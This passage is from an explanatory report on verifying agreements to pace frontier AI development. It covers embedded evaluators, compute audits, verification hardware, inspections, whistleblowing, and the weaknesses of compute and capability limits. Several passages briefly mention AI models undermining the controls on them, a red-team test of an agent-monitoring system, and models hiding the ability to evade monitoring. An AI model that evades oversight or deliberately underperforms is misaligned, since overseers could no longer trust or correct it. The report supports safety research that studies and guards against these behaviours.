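Rival AI companies have also let the same outside evaluator examine unreleased models that they hide from each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. This was a pilot on the risks of AI agents, and it did not measure pace.

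### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI had also promised to accept embedded evaluators, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman pledged.

The published terms support this criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo's access has set limits, but OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain them publicly.

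On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definitive finding. A pacing agreement would therefore have to specify what evaluators can see, or each company will decide this for itself.

### What evaluators can establish

Evaluators are well placed to check whether a company did what it promised. In one exercise, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR reports that they found several previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI could then fix. Without the exercise, outsiders would have known only that a monitoring system existed.

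Establishing that a company's precautions are sufficient is much harder. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. For now, an agreement could require a particular test and have evaluators confirm that the company ran it properly, but they could not certify that a model that passed was safe.

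Evaluators also become targets for thieves because they may know the secrets of several competing developers. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

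### Records of computing power

A developer that is pacing should use less of its computing power to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check this:

1. The company logs everything its chips do, including who started each job, when, on what type of chip and with what data.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
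3. It publishes the share of computing power that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks the published figures.

In one example, a developer that is not pacing uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities, while one that is pacing uses 20%. The pacing developer uses 51% to serve customers, so it can earn money from the chips it takes away from research.

The logs record which AI agent started each research job, so they would also help show how much research AI systems do. They could help verify a waiting period between models, like the one Amodei has proposed. They could also back up claims that outsiders now have to take on trust. Cotra notes, for instance, that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after safety incidents.

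Rivals would learn how a developer divides its computing power, but not how its methods work. They would also see short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, which an auditor could pick at random in proportion to their size. Suppose that 10% of the computing power in this group really went to capabilities. The chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions concerns a wrongly classed project is

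1 − 0.9^30 = 96%.

If only 2% of projects were wrongly classed, the chance of catching at least one would be 45% with one report and 97% with six reports, or about three months of reporting. This assumes that readers would recognise a wrongly classed project from its description.

Dean and Larsen do not think basic logs and audits would be reliable if a company had strong reasons to mislead. With further measures, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a developer's total computing power, one that reported spending 20% on capabilities might really be spending 26%, almost a third more. Auditors could still easily tell that developer apart from one that spent 66%.

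This proposal dates from November 2026 and has not been tried, but companies already have some of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. It also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents.

### Checks that keep models secret

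Governments that distrust each other will want proof that a rival's records are true, but neither will hand over its models, data or code. Baker and colleagues describe equipment that could examine these and report only whether the developer had complied. One version would work as follows:

1. A developer declares a training run and gives the code, data and model to a small group of computers that both sides guard.
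2. These computers repeat parts of the run and compare the results with the developer's.
3. Sensors in the data centre, such as power meters, show roughly how much computing took place in total.
4. Inspectors learn whether the results matched and whether the declared work accounts for the total.

A second version intercepts data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work. Engineers could fit interception devices and the power meters to existing data centres, although the strongest interception devices would need new hardware around the chips. A third version uses security features inside the chips to record what the chips do. It could give the most complete picture, but operators might have to replace chips that lack secure versions of these features.

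If the equipment works, rivals learn almost nothing except whether the developer complied, but a flaw might expose much more, so each side would have to inspect the designs and the finished devices. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but judged that a determined state could probably defeat all three versions until researchers made substantial progress. Engineers still have to design suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and specialists then have to try to break them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for tamper-proof hardware and attempts to defeat it, and Baker and colleagues still listed both as needed a year later.

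### Inspections and reports by staff

On-site inspections could show that a known data centre contains the declared number of chips and that nobody has interfered with the sensors. But inspections also reveal the building's location, size and layout, which a rival could use to plan sabotage. Inspecting Soviet atomic plants in 1946 would have raised the same problem. Governments have learned how to run inspections from earlier arms control treaties, but they would have to agree on the rules and train people who understand AI data centres. They would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence and people who know about undeclared sites to find them.

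Staff can report violations of any kind, including ones that leave no trace in the records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They suggest limiting reports to specified subjects and keeping them confidential, so that rivals do not learn unrelated secrets. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Both methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 100 people and 18% with ten.

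Automated research is also a problem for these methods, because fewer people need to know about any one project as AI systems do more of the work. Staff reports are among the quickest protections to set up, but they may become less effective just when an agreement most depends on them.

| Method | What rivals could learn | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | What the evaluators publish, or lose to thieves | In use at Anthropic, with narrower pilots at OpenAI |
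| Audited records of computing power | How a developer divides its computing power, and outlines of some projects | Companies have some of the data but need common definitions and auditors |
| Secure chips, sensors and devices that intercept data | Very little, unless the equipment has a flaw | Needs research, attempts to break it, manufacture and installation |
| Inspections | Where data centres are and how large they are | Familiar from arms control, but needs an agreement and trained inspectors |
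| Protected reports by staff | Only the specified subjects, if the rules work | Needs legal protection and a trusted recipient, but no new technology |

### Why computing power is a weak limit

Many proposals would limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, because inspectors can estimate that number from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses such a limit as a proxy for danger, explaining that AI safety is not yet understood well enough to support a better rule.

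In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt that this limit would be enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had usually been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure covers all stages of training and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have taken more than 10^26 operations.

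Runs of this size are not hard to find yet. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would then occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days, well within the range that Baker and colleagues had in mind, which is thousands of chips for several months. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year:

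| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

A limit that stayed at 10^26 would allow models to become more capable every year as algorithms improved. Lowering the limit to offset those improvements would, after about three years, bring it down to training runs almost too small for these methods to detect. At the doubled rate of progress, this would take about a year and a half.

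Computing power is still worth monitoring, since Kaplan also calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Dean and Larsen suggest limiting the share of computing power that goes to capabilities work. This would also slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which a limit on the size of a single training run would not do.

### What capability measures miss

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

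Loss is useful because researchers can forecast from it how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards good results. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces figures that Kaplan used to show the problem. They compare loss with an index that combines many capability tests:

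| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. Kaplan also objects that choices about training and test format can change the loss, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each developer calculates loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at two companies but not the values themselves.

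He would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep helping outside evaluators.

The index for overall capability works only while some tests remain hard. In the simplest version of the statistics behind such indices, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

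1 / (1 + exp(*d* − *c*)),

where *c* is the model's capability and *d* is the question's difficulty. If *c* and *d* are equal, the model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and one unit more of capability raises this to 73. A model three units above the difficulty gets 95 right, and one more unit adds only three, which luck could explain. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few tests are still hard enough to show what the best models cannot do, and suggests using unsolved problems. These would extend the range, but nobody knows their difficulty in advance.

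The other two measures are less mature. A model that does badly on a test of evading monitoring may lack the ability or may be hiding it. The effect of AI on research is also hard to estimate. METR's results for Anthropic's rate of progress include both 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and with results that far apart, nobody could enforce a limit of 1.5 times.

All three also describe a model that already exists, so they reveal a breach only after the developer has the new capability. Limits on computing power can stop a training run before it finishes. An agreement would therefore work better if it combined these limits with capability tests, using records of computing power to catch a breach early and the tests to check whether the limits still match the danger.

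### Preparations by lead time

Both lists run from the shortest lead time to the longest. The times are rough judgements, since Anthropic's 33 days are the only measured figure. The first list contains work that is useful even if no agreement follows:

1. Companies protect staff who report safety violations and name an outside body to receive the reports. They can do this within weeks, although protection in law takes longer.
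2. Developers admit embedded evaluators. This takes a month or two where the two sides have worked together before, and probably much longer where evaluators need training and security checks.
3. Developers log their computing power by purpose and publish the totals. Those with good internal records could start within months.
4. Researchers build harder capability tests and better measures of how much research AI does. They can produce first versions within months but will have to keep replacing them.
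5. Engineers develop sensors, devices that intercept data and tamper-proof enclosures in the open, and pay outsiders to look for flaws. This probably takes a year or more.
6. Chip makers build stronger security features into new chips. This takes years, because designers have to finish the chips before data centres can begin to replace old ones.

The second list needs the cooperation of rival developers or governments:

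1. The parties agree on what counts as capabilities work and how to convert between types of chip. They could settle this within months if technical staff prepare drafts first.
2. They choose evaluators whom all of them trust, and decide what those evaluators may see and tell the other parties. American companies could do this in months, but the United States and China would probably need longer.
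3. Governments declare their large data centres and admit inspectors. Negotiation and training could take a year or more.
4. Both sides build and guard the shared computers that check training runs, and install approved sensors in each other's data centres. This cannot begin until the equipment has survived serious attempts to break it.
5. Operators replace or isolate chips that inspectors cannot check, which could take several years across two countries.
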